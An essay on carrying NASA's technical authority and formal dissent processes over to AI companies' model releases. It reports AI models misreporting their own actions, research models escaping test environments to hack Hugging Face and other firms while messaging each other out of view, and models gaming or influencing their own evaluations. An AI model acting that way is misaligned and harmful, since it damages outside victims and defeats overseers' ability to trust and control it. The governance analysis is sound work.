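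Other staff stay and talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should deploy future models only internally, and others thought they should stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

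OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point also applies to the channels for objecting. A process that starts when a company proposes a release will miss a dangerous model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including any that it uses for large-scale research without human direction. But a report can come out after the model is in use, so staff may be objecting to a decision the company has already carried out.

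### What these accounts can prove

People whose objections succeed have little reason to resign or call a reporter, which makes internal channels look worse in public accounts. If OpenAI had given the evaluator two more weeks, there would probably be no essay about it. But fear, money and confidentiality agreements keep unhappy people quiet, which makes the channels look better. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

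The accounts are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. Robinson's account deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because he gave his name, so readers can judge what his job allowed him to see. The Axios report is harder to dismiss as the view of one disappointed employee because it draws on two dozen people. However, they were not a random sample of staff, and fearing a model is different from having raised an objection that managers ignored.

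Statistics from other industries need care too. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems, because about 75% of the commission's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also gone to their employers first. Most victims of retaliation would therefore be internal reporters even if reporting internally added no risk.

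AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many objections they receive, how many are anonymous, how often an objection changes a decision, and how many objectors later report retaliation. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own channel, but Anthropic had not committed to publishing regular results. NASA's centres keep lists of their formal dissents but don't publish them.

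## What would NASA's system look like inside an AI company?

An AI company could copy most of NASA's system by giving a group of its own engineers control of the rules for releasing models, and by letting anyone on staff take a technical objection as far as the board. No leading developer has published rules that do both. Writing the release rules is harder. Many of the standards NASA's engineers enforce are backed by decades of testing, while an AI company has to invent its own, and its tests of whether a model meets them may miss the behaviour it is worried about.

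### Earlier lessons from spaceflight

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control future AI systems, then resigned. Tangermann's *Safety Theater* quotes him asking in a 2024 podcast whether OpenAI's path was "more like the Apollo program or more like the Titanic". The Inquirer's *Former OpenAI employee* reports that he pointed to NASA's many measures for getting the Apollo 13 crew home. An AI developer that followed this example would prepare for its own mistakes.

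In his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders compares AI companies with the Manhattan Project instead. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Saunders concludes that nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and that people with no money or power at stake should take part in the decision. The Manhattan Project is a better comparison than Apollo here because most of the people an AI model could harm have not agreed to the risk, as astronauts do.

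*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 post published under the name Moonshot Safety, credits Apollo's success to a series of test flights, each with criteria that NASA had to meet before the next, and to review boards that could halt progress. It proposes an independent body with the same power over AI companies, and at least 60 business days for outside testers to examine each frontier model. The post overstates how orderly Apollo was when it claims that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule. In 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon partly because the lunar module it was supposed to test was not ready. Even a careful programme needs someone to decide when it can safely depart from the plan.

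*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters to argue that dissenters need "protected channels, standing, and real capacity to affect decisions" as well as a culture that permits dissent. It warns against treating any one safeguard, such as an official critic or a documentation rule, as a component that a company can simply add. The same warning applies to NASA's system, which would mostly add paperwork at a company that copied the procedures but let the same executives decide everything.

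### Rules and exceptions

The company's technical authority would be a reporting line of engineers led by someone as senior as the head of product. These engineers would write the release requirements, which would specify the tests a model must take, the results it needs and the safeguards that must be working. Product teams would still set their own goals for price, speed and features, but they could not change or waive a release requirement. At a company like OpenAI, this would take power over these requirements away from the leaders who also want to release the model.

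The company would also have to separate exceptions from changes to the rules. NASA distinguishes a waiver from a permanent change to a requirement, which applies to every project and goes to the office responsible for it. An AI company whose new model fails a test might be tempted to rewrite its policy so that the model complies, which would leave no record of an exception. Under NASA's approach, the product team would have to request a waiver for that model, and anyone who thought the rule was wrong would have to argue separately for changing it.

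NASA projects fill in a compliance matrix, a table that lists the requirements, whether the project meets each one, and who can approve an exception. A similar table for each AI release would let a director quickly see which requirements the model doesn't meet.

Some exceptions should need more than one approval. NASA's software handbook says a waiver often requires approval from both the engineering and safety authorities. For a model that can carry out cyberattacks, an AI company might require approval from both its testing engineers and its security engineers, since each group would know about different ways the model could go wrong.

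### Money and signatures

NASA's rule on independent funding still allows a programme to fund its technical authorities, as long as nobody can use the money to influence their technical judgement or threaten their positions. NASA reviewed this arrangement in 2018 and kept it, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). All of an AI company's money comes from the same investors and customers, but its board could set the technical authority's budget once a year and forbid managers to cut it.

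The authority's budget would have to include computing power, since engineers cannot test a model without it. The authority's own managers would write its engineers' appraisals and set their bonuses, which would not reward releasing on time. The company would also have to stop executives from dissolving the authority in a reorganisation. A change like OpenAI's dissolution of its Preparedness team, which the OECD recorded, should require the board's consent, although this helps only if the board is independent of the executives.

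Required concurrence would be a bigger change. Leaders at a company like OpenAI would need the technical authority's signature before a release, and the head of product would have to accept the remaining risk by name. Anthropic already requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain Risk Reports, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. That rule is a step in this direction. Companies should also require these signatures for internal deployment and risky tests, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

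NASA also asks the people who will bear a risk to consent to it, which an AI company can do only in part. It can ask its customers, but not the patients of a hospital that a criminal might attack with the company's model. An outside reviewer could represent those patients, though imperfectly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

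### Dissent and records

A dissent at NASA can go no higher than the Administrator, but a company's chief executive answers to a board, so a company can add another step. An objection would go to the decision-maker's superior, then to the chief executive, and then to the board's safety committee. At each step the dissenter would get a written answer, and the next level up would learn of the dispute. The directors would have to be available at short notice and would need an expert independent of management to help them follow the technical argument.

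Dissenters would also need protection after they left. Saunders points out that under OpenAI's former exit agreements, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then pressed them to sign away their right to tell the public or the government. A dissent process should rule out anything similar.

The company would keep all the test reports, waivers, dissents and answers for each release in one file, even if it disbanded the teams that wrote them. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically save every version of a program, while companies record decisions about its changing goals in scattered documents, if at all. Waivers should expire, perhaps after 60 days or when the next version comes out, so they do not pile up unreviewed as many of the shuttle's did.

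A company's lawyers might object to this system because a written warning could end up in court if the release went badly. That is a real risk to the company, but a manager who knows a court may read the warning has a reason to take it seriously.

### One release, step by step

In this hypothetical release, with invented numbers and deadlines, a company has built a model that carries out long computer tasks, such as repairing software. One of the company's release requirements, on honesty, limits how often the model may misreport its own actions, for example by claiming to have run a check that it skipped. In a standard test of 2,000 tasks, it may do so in no more than ten (0.5%). The model does so in 24 (1.2%).

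The product team asks for a waiver. It has built a monitor, a separate program that compares the model's reports with a log of its actions, and the monitor caught 17 of the 24 false reports. If it did as well in everyday use, customers would receive an uncaught false report in 0.35% of tasks, which is below the limit.

The technical authority's engineer refuses because 24 cases are too few to measure the monitor's catch rate reliably. The monitor might catch only half of false reports, in which case 0.6% of tasks would end with an uncaught false report.

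The head of product and the head of the technical authority then agree on a compromise. The company will release the model with the monitor under a 60-day waiver, and the model must ask the customer before it sends a message, spends money or deletes anything.

A researcher who helped train the model dissents. They gave it 150 tasks that each took more than an hour, and it misreported in nine (6%). The standard test contains few tasks that long. The product lead replies that the researcher chose tasks on which earlier models had failed, so 6% is probably too high. Both points are correct, and their joint memo lists them as agreed facts. Nobody knows how often the model misreports in ordinary long tasks. The researcher wants two weeks to find out, and the product lead wants to release the model on the agreed terms.

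| Working day | Document | Decision | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test report and compliance table | The authority's engineer records that the model fails the requirement | None; the team can fix the model or request a waiver |
| 2 | Waiver request, with reasons, a risk evaluation and the monitor's results | The product lead asks to release at 1.2% for 90 days and informs the head of product | Answer within three days |
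| 5 | Written refusal | The authority's engineer refuses, and the product lead disputes it | Both heads settle the dispute or escalate it within three days |
| 8 | 60-day waiver | Both heads agree on the compromise; the authority's head concurs and the head of product accepts the remaining risk | Staff can dissent within two days |
| 9 | Notice of dissent | The researcher dissents; the team can keep preparing but cannot release | Joint memo within two days |
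| 11 | Joint memo | Both sides approve it and send it to the chief executive, with a copy to the board's safety committee | Answer within two days |
| 13 | Chief executive's decision | The chief executive rejects the dissent because customers will approve risky actions | Appeal within one day |
| 14 | Appeal | The researcher goes to the safety committee | Answer within three days |
| 17 | Committee's decision | The committee allows the release but limits unattended tasks to 30 minutes, and orders a test of 700 randomly chosen long tasks | Results within ten days |
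| 18 | Release record, with every earlier document attached | The company releases the model, three days later than planned | The waiver expires in 60 days |
| 27 | Second test report: 14 false reports in 700 tasks, or 2% | The committee keeps the 30-minute limit | The team must meet the 0.5% limit or request another waiver before this one expires |

The researcher had overestimated the problem but was right that the standard test had missed it. The chief executive rejected the dissent and the committee partly accepted it, which delayed the company by three days. Because the authority's head had signed the compromise, a different engineer should have guided the researcher through the process.

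If the authority's head had refused to sign any waiver, the chief executive could still have overruled them, as NASA's Administrator can, but would have had to sign a decision that went to the board. The example also assumes that the directors can understand an argument about sampling within three days, which not every board could do.

### Where would the 0.5% come from?

The safety factor of 1.5 in the pressure tank example came from an agency standard. Engineers can check it by filling tanks until they burst, and a tank behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. AI companies have no settled engineering standard for how often a model may misreport its actions. The authority in the example might have chosen a limit of 0.5% because the previous model's rate was 0.4%. That is a sensible way to stop models from getting worse, but it does not show that 0.5% is safe.

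AI companies write their own limits for much more serious dangers too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, but describes them as "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. That may be the best anyone can do now, but it gives an engineer much less to enforce than a numerical limit would.

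The policies also change often. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. Some changes strengthened it, including the one that gave the Trust its new powers over external review. OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 by dropping its promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Either way, engineers cannot build up years of experience with a rule that keeps changing.

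The tests are also uncertain. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to elicit them. According to the Moonshot Safety post, Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could influence its evaluation this way.

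Better statistics would solve part of the problem. In the worked example, a model that misreports in exactly ten of 2,000 tasks passes, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%, the authority would have to allow no more than four false reports. This stricter limit is the closest equivalent to a safety factor, but it protects only against an unlucky sample of the kinds of tasks already in the test. It would not have exposed the trouble with long tasks, because the test included so few of them.

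Not all of NASA's standards are as complete as those for the tank. NASA had much weaker tools for some of the dangers that most threatened its crews, such as the foam that hit Columbia and the cracks in Orion's heat shield. In such cases, a technical authority has to judge whether anyone understands the problem well enough to proceed. Engineers at an AI company could make the same kind of judgment.

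Until better standards exist, the most useful requirements may be about how the company tests its models. They could specify how many tasks to use, who chooses them, whether a second team must reproduce the results, and whether the model may help build its own test.

The company should also refuse to loosen a limit for a model after seeing its results. Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing core assumptions in their financial model. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off a run, and the bank collapsed. The risk staff themselves made this change, so putting a separate group in charge of the rules does not guarantee that the group will uphold them.

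### What could a dissent rest on?

Hyde and colleagues describe NASA's formal dissent process as "data-driven" and expect dissenters to bring a well-supported argument. Someone who objects to an AI release can rarely calculate the chance of a disaster, but they may be able to reproduce an example of dangerous behaviour or identify a gap in the tests, such as the missing long tasks. They could also point to a problem that has grown over several versions, or to a reassuring result that a second team could not reproduce.

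Saunders's essay offers a way to weigh such evidence. It ranks arguments for a system's safety, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risk is impossible
2. A solid theory that gives precise estimates of the risk
3. A safety case, meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, that scientists broadly accept and that tests support
4. Extensive tests that try to find dangerous abilities and fail
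5. Dangerous behaviour that the developers have understood and fixed at its root
6. Dangerous behaviour that they have only patched
7. An argument in which independent critics have found serious holes
8. An argument that nobody independent has examined
9. "Vibes"

Saunders thinks that a proof is impossible for AI and that a precise theory probably is too. He wrote the list as a standard for developers, but it could also help dissenters. Someone who cannot prove that a model is dangerous may still be able to show that the evidence for its safety is weaker than the company believes.

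In the worked example, the monitor is a patch. It catches some false reports, but nobody knows why the model makes them, so the model may have similar faults that nobody has noticed. Saunders considers patches unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic. The researcher could have made this argument without new tests, and it would have kept the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model. Rodney Rocha's best argument about Columbia was of the same kind.

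### Should the technical authority have a veto?

In the system described so far, the chief executive can overrule the technical authority. The Moonshot Safety post argues for something stronger, a power to halt development that is "structural, not advisory". Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers' lack of a veto among the signs that a company's incentives favour release. They also ask what use a test is if leaders routinely go ahead when a product fails it. With a veto, the authority could block the release of a failing model however much money was at stake.

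The strongest argument against a veto is that it would change who gets the job. A chief executive appointing someone who could stop any release would have good reason to pick a person who would rarely do so. An adviser would be less threatening, so the chief executive might accept someone more expert or more sceptical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten planned releases have serious hidden problems. A compliant veto holder notices three and stops all of them, while a sharper adviser notices eight and persuades the leaders to stop four. The adviser prevents more harm, and would do worse only if the leaders acted on fewer than three of the eight warnings.

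This is a good reason not to let the chief executive choose the veto holder, but a weaker reason to have no veto. The board's safety committee could appoint someone for a fixed term, and only the committee could dismiss them. Chief executives can choose compliant advisers too, and one who wants to release a model has little reason to appoint a persuasive sceptic.

Persuasion is also least reliable under pressure, when a company most needs it to work. Kroll and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the point again each time. They also cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. An adviser whose job is to object could have little effect for the same reason.

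There is a middle course between advice and a veto. Many large technology companies give an online service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure over a period. If the service uses it up, its engineers delay new features until it is reliable again. Leaders can often override the delay, but Kroll and colleagues explain that doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. NASA's system is similar, because a refusal stands unless a manager takes the dispute to someone more senior.

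Error budgets have an advantage that AI safety rules often lack, because an outage quickly hurts the company itself, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

For most releases, letting the chief executive override the technical authority under strict conditions still seems better than giving the authority a veto while the limits are so uncertain. An unbreakable veto would be hard to justify over a figure like 0.5%, which the authority might have chosen by looking at the previous model. To override an objection, the chief executive should have to sign an explanation, notify the board before the release and commission a review of how the model behaves afterwards. The case for a veto is stronger when a model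 might help to kill large numbers of people, because the harm from a mistaken release may be irreversible, whereas a needless delay wastes time and money. The board could hold that veto, provided its directors are independent enough to use it.

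## Can formal dissent keep up with AI release cycles?

A formal dissent could fit into an AI company's release cycle if the company resolved it within about three weeks and let staff raise it before the final tests. NASA's ordinary pace would be too slow, because OpenAI released a new leading model about every nine weeks in 2026, and a dissent at NASA's Ames Research Center can take nearly eight weeks to reach headquarters. A faster process would still miss some dangers, because a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it.

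### Nine weeks between models

endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a page on a website that tracks how long companies support their software, gives the dates of OpenAI's releases. The company's leading models since March 2026 were GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November). The gaps were 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, an average of 64.

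Anthropic released models more often, partly because it sells two lines of powerful models, Opus and Fable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each model, which seems to be a year after release. If so, Anthropic released eight Opus and Fable models between 5 February and 9 November, or one every 40 days on average. Two came only 12 days apart. Google waited 93 days between its previews of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

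These figures leave out smaller releases. OpenAI released five other language models between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that with so many releases "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*).

NASA's missions are usually much further apart than AI releases. More than three years passed between Artemis I and Artemis II, and two years between Starliner's last uncrewed test and its first flight with a crew. The shuttle flew more often, but Michael Griffin chose to launch Discovery in 2006 partly to avoid rushing through six flights in the programme's final year. Six flights a year is one every 61 days, which is close to OpenAI's normal pace.

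NASA's final review is short, however. The Artemis II flight readiness review took two days, according to *NASA says its Artemis 2 moon rocket is all fixed up*. It ended on 12 March, 20 days before the first planned launch attempt (NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch*, 2026). An engineer who dissented that day and used all the time Ames allows would have received the centre's final answer in early May, weeks after the crew landed. NASA therefore also depends on early objections, quick hearings for urgent disputes, and its own willingness to postpone a launch.

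### How long testers get

Staff at an AI company have much less than nine weeks to object to a finished model, because they cannot test it until it exists. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public information on how long outside testers had before each release. The author used an AI model for the research and checked only some of the results, so individual figures may be wrong. Many companies also disclose nothing about timing. The list includes:

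- **GPT-5, August 2025:** METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had three weeks.
- **Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026:** The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days.
- **GPT-5.5, April 2026:** SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

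Companies' own staff may get more time than this, but outside testers have little power to ask for more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often have to share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". An employee with a right to formal dissent could ask for more time on a tester's behalf.

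The best-known dispute over testing time concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set the date in advance and invited staff to a release party before testing had begun. The safety team then fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from some employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

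OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough but admitted it was not the best way to run them. In April he had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested.

That was a sensible plan, because it gave leaders a practical alternative if the tests went badly. But it did not help employees who thought a week was too short to find a problem. Many of them expected GPT-4o to pass, and were upset that the company treated its new safety process as an afterthought. A formal dissent would have suited that complaint well. Someone could have filed one in April, when there were still weeks to settle it, against keeping the release date.

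### A dissent with three levels

The table compares three timetables for an employee to take an objection to a senior manager, then to the chief executive, and finally to the board's safety committee. The first adds up the Ames limits of almost ten working days for each of four stages. The other two are assumptions. In the ordinary one, the two sides take three working days to write a joint memo, and each level takes four to decide, including time to appeal. In the urgent one, the memo takes two days and each level takes one.

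| Timetable | Working days | Calendar days | Share of OpenAI's 64-day gap | Share of Anthropic's 40-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ames, at its limit** | 40 | 56 | 87% | 140% |
| **Company, ordinary** | 15 | 21 | 33% | 53% |
| **Company, urgent** | 5 | 7 | 11% | 18% |

If Anthropic handled dissent at Ames's pace, it would usually release another model before resolving a dispute about the previous one. The ordinary company timetable is more realistic, and it would not reduce the number of releases by a third, because companies work on several models at once and many disputes would end at the first level, after about a week and a half.

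OpenAI has already had a similar delay. It released GPT-6 Astra some weeks late after the Hugging Face intrusion, but still only 56 days after GPT-5.6, which is less than its average gap between releases. A three-week delay would be expensive, but a leading company can evidently survive one.

The more serious problem is that test results arrive late. According to miclchen, METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before OpenAI released the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, the gap was five days. If those results had alarmed someone at OpenAI, a dissent would have run past the release date even on the urgent timetable. A company that wants dissent to affect releases therefore has to postpone a release while a serious dissent is open, because managers could otherwise win any late dispute by keeping to the schedule.

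### Harm before release

Objections to a rocket launch have an obvious deadline, because nobody can call off a launch after lift-off. An AI model has no equivalent moment. A company trains it, uses it internally, shows it to testers and releases it to a few customers before offering it to everyone, and then keeps updating it.

Most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A dissent process that began with a release proposal would never have applied to that model.

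OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than it used for its public products. Many copies of a research model worked on separate problems, some of which may have had no solution. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on an internal system. When they got stuck, they looked for answers elsewhere, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

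In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw models leaving messages and reaching the internet. That was enough time to run a three-week dissent process twice. But the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not understand how significant the messages were, and testing resumed. If a member of the team had formally objected to further tests in May, a rule like NASA's would have required the company to tell at least two levels of management.

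Once the tests resumed, any appeal would have been too slow. The models had started exchanging messages again by 8 July, and broke into Hugging Face three days later. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on those tests. When a danger develops that fast, a company needs automatic alerts and staff who can stop the work immediately, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule now expects them to. Formal dissent is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to run the tests without monitoring and whether to restart them after a failure.

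Neither technical authority nor formal dissent works if nobody notices the problem. The opinion article *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic checked its own records after an announcement by OpenAI and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data during one break-in and installed malware during another.

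Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. He expects a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or internal tests. Some testers therefore want companies to involve them during training instead of right before a release.

OpenAI has since added an earlier checkpoint. According to its safety report on Astra, the model had to pass tests of whether it respected its limits, then spend an initial period in restricted use, before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. The checkpoint gives employees an internal decision they can challenge, much as a flight readiness review does at NASA. But it still comes after much of the training, and the models behind the July intrusion had begun leaving messages for one another during a training run in May. Staff should be able to challenge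 decisions earlier, starting with whether to begin a large training run and with what safeguards.

### What can a company take back?

Companies can quickly undo some releases but not others. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content that might break its rules (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). Two months later it published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two other models. OpenAI could not have recalled those models, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on their own computers.

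Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. An attacker who has used it to plan a biological weapon still has the plan. Companies are reluctant to withdraw models because customers build products on them. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI generally gives six months. Those promises should not prevent an emergency withdrawal, but breaking them would upset customers.

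The table suggests how a company could match its dissent process to what it can undo.

| Step | What can the company undo? | How should it handle a dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Small update to a model it hosts** | Almost everything, by restoring the old version | Release the update, then hear the dissent |
| **Release to a small group of customers** | Their access, and perhaps some of the harm | Hold an urgent hearing before releasing more widely |
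| **First wide release of a model with a new dangerous ability** | Access, but not the help that attackers have already received | Complete the full process first |
| **Internal test with weakened safeguards** | The test, but not a break-in | Pause the test, and complete the full process before restarting |
| **Publishing weights** | Nothing, once others have copied them | Complete the full process first, including the board |

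A full dissent is worth the three weeks it takes when a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is the clearest case, because the company permanently loses control of them, while waiting only delays the release. A change to the length of a chatbot's answers would not justify the process.

Small updates can add up, though, and some are accidental. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in some settings. In doing so, it mistakenly reduced the time in another setting too, and did not restore it until February. The mistake was probably harmless, but staff had no decision to dissent from. A similar mistake could weaken a safeguard. Companies need automated tests for every update, and staff should be able to dissent from the rule for which updates count as small.

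### A run of uneventful releases

Frequent releases also give a company more chances to become complacent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, argued in September 2026 that AI companies are prone to the process Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Each time a company releases a more capable model without a catastrophe, people accept a little more risk as normal, which makes it harder to argue that the next model needs stricter tests.

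They base this on three disasters: the loss of Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Across these cases they identify four causes:

- Pressure to produce made caution look like an obstacle.
- People took the absence of an accident as proof of safety.
- Important information did not reach those who could act on it.
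- Independent overseers came to rely on the organisations they were supposed to check.

Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI development. They consider AI companies more exposed than NASA or Boeing were, because the companies are young and understand their products less well.

The pace of releases strengthens this argument. The shuttle flew 24 times in almost five years before Challenger was lost. At one release every 40 days, Anthropic would reach 24 releases in a little over two and a half years. Even if each release had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, Anthropic would have a 62% chance of getting through all 24 without one. A new model also differs more from its predecessor than one shuttle flight did from the next, so a good record should count for less.

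But the three cases cannot show how likely an AI company is to fail in the same way. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators study organisations that have had disasters. An organisation that faced the same pressures and avoided an accident would not be in the sample. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases can be used to explain how the process works, but not to estimate how often it ends in failure.

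They also concede that their evidence about AI companies has an innocent explanation. Researchers might resign, and safety policies might keep changing, because a company is learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also know much more about this danger than NASA did before Challenger, but that knowledge may not help if the pressures stay the same.

One proposed test of whether a company is learning or normalizing risk is to look at what prompts it to change its safety policies. A company that is learning would change them when new evidence about safety appears, while one that is normalizing risk would loosen them in response to competitors. The record from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face intrusion and its finding about Astra's cyber abilities.

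Their remedy is close to formal dissent. They want companies to document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain under pressure to release. They also want fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models, with earlier releases treated as "precedent rather than proof". That is a good rule for a much more capable model, but for a small update, a good record with nearly the same model is useful evidence, and ignoring it would waste testers' time.

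### Starting earlier and deciding faster

There are three good replies to the worry that formal dissent is too slow for AI. The first is that NASA can move quickly too, since its rules let people present an urgent dispute orally and write it up later. But the safety of a quick hearing depends on what happens if it doesn't settle the question. NASA's review of Discovery's valves in February 2009 ended without a consensus, so the launch waited. When Thiokol's managers reconsidered the Challenger launch, they treated inconclusive evidence as favouring flight. An AI company could safely hear a dissent in a day if it agreed beforehand to delay the release whenever a dispute remained unresolved.

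Staff can also dissent during training. Well before the final version of a model is ready, managers decide which tests to run, how long they will take and what safeguards to use. If the company records these as formal decisions, staff can challenge them while there is still time to change the schedule. This would have worked for the complaint about GPT-4o, but it works less well for faults that appear only in the last tests.

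Releasing a model in stages also allows some time for dissent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July only after a staggered rollout that the US government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A few days is enough for an urgent hearing but not for the ordinary process. Barkett and colleagues add that staging protects people only if the company needs positive evidence of safety to move to the next stage. If the rollout continues automatically unless someone proves that the model is dangerous, dissenters bear the burden of proof, as engineers did the night before the Challenger launch.

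With these changes, a company could hear a dissent quickly, but the tests a dissenter asks for may still take weeks. If a company decides a dispute in one week and then orders the 20 business days of testing that the EU's code recommends, it delays the release by five weeks, almost as long as Anthropic's average gap between models. Competitors will keep updating their models in that time. In the week that OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their own leading models.

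More testing may not settle the argument either. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them, so a dissenter could win two more weeks of testing and learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The company would then face the harder decision of whether to release a model it still did not understand.

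## Can an AI company make its technical authority independent?

An AI company can protect its technical authority from the managers who want to release a product, but would struggle to protect it from the people who control the company. NASA has a similar problem, since the Administrator can overrule every technical authority. But the Administrator answers to Congress, and outside bodies examine NASA's work and publish what they find. At an AI company, the chief executive, board and controlling shareholders can rewrite the rules that protect the technical authority, and many of them have a financial stake in the next release.

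### Who checks NASA

Congress sets NASA's budget, and the Senate confirms its Administrator. NASA's inspector general has a separate staff of auditors and reports to Congress as well as to the agency. Only the President can dismiss the inspector general. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reports every year on how well NASA manages its risks. The inspector general told the public how badly the Artemis I heat shield had broken up, and the panel questioned NASA's waiver for Starliner's thrusters.

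None of these overseers decides whether a mission flies. NASA launched Artemis II about two years after the inspector general's warning. The Administrator appoints the safety panel's members and can revise the rulebook that gives technical authorities their powers. Isaacman reorganised both lines of authority with one letter in May 2026. But he had to defend the change in public, and Congress and the inspector general could question him about it.

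AI companies have some outside supervision too. California makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, and two attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. But no outside body reports each year on how an AI company treats its engineers' objections.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board once had about as much formal power as a company's overseers can have. It belonged to a nonprofit that fully controlled the business, and its directors chose their own successors. They had no duty to make money for investors, whom OpenAI had advised to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a working paper by two Harvard legal scholars, reconstruct what happened when the board used its power:

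- **17 November:** Four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had only a few minutes' notice.
- **19 November:** Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers had pressed for Altman's return, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.
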